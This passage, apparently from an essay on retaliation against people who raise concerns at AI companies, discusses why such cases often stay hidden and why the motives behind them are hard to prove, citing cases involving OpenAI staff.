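Some retaliation also never becomes public. The people in these cases were mostly well-known researchers or executives who could expect to find other work and whose posts reporters would read. A contractor whose agency quietly stops sending her assignments has neither advantage. Others may settle and sign a confidentiality agreement, or never learn that they missed a promotion because they raised a concern. The number of public cases could therefore be a large overestimate or underestimate of how badly AI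 companies treat people who speak up.

Motives are hard to prove even when a case is well documented, partly because a company can have several at once. OpenAI's leaders may have sincerely believed that Korbak endangered company secrets and also found his arguments about METR tiresome. A manager who is tired of a critic may, without realizing it, see a breach of trust in something he would have forgiven in a colleague he liked. Balesni seemed unsure about the motives. He wrote that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".
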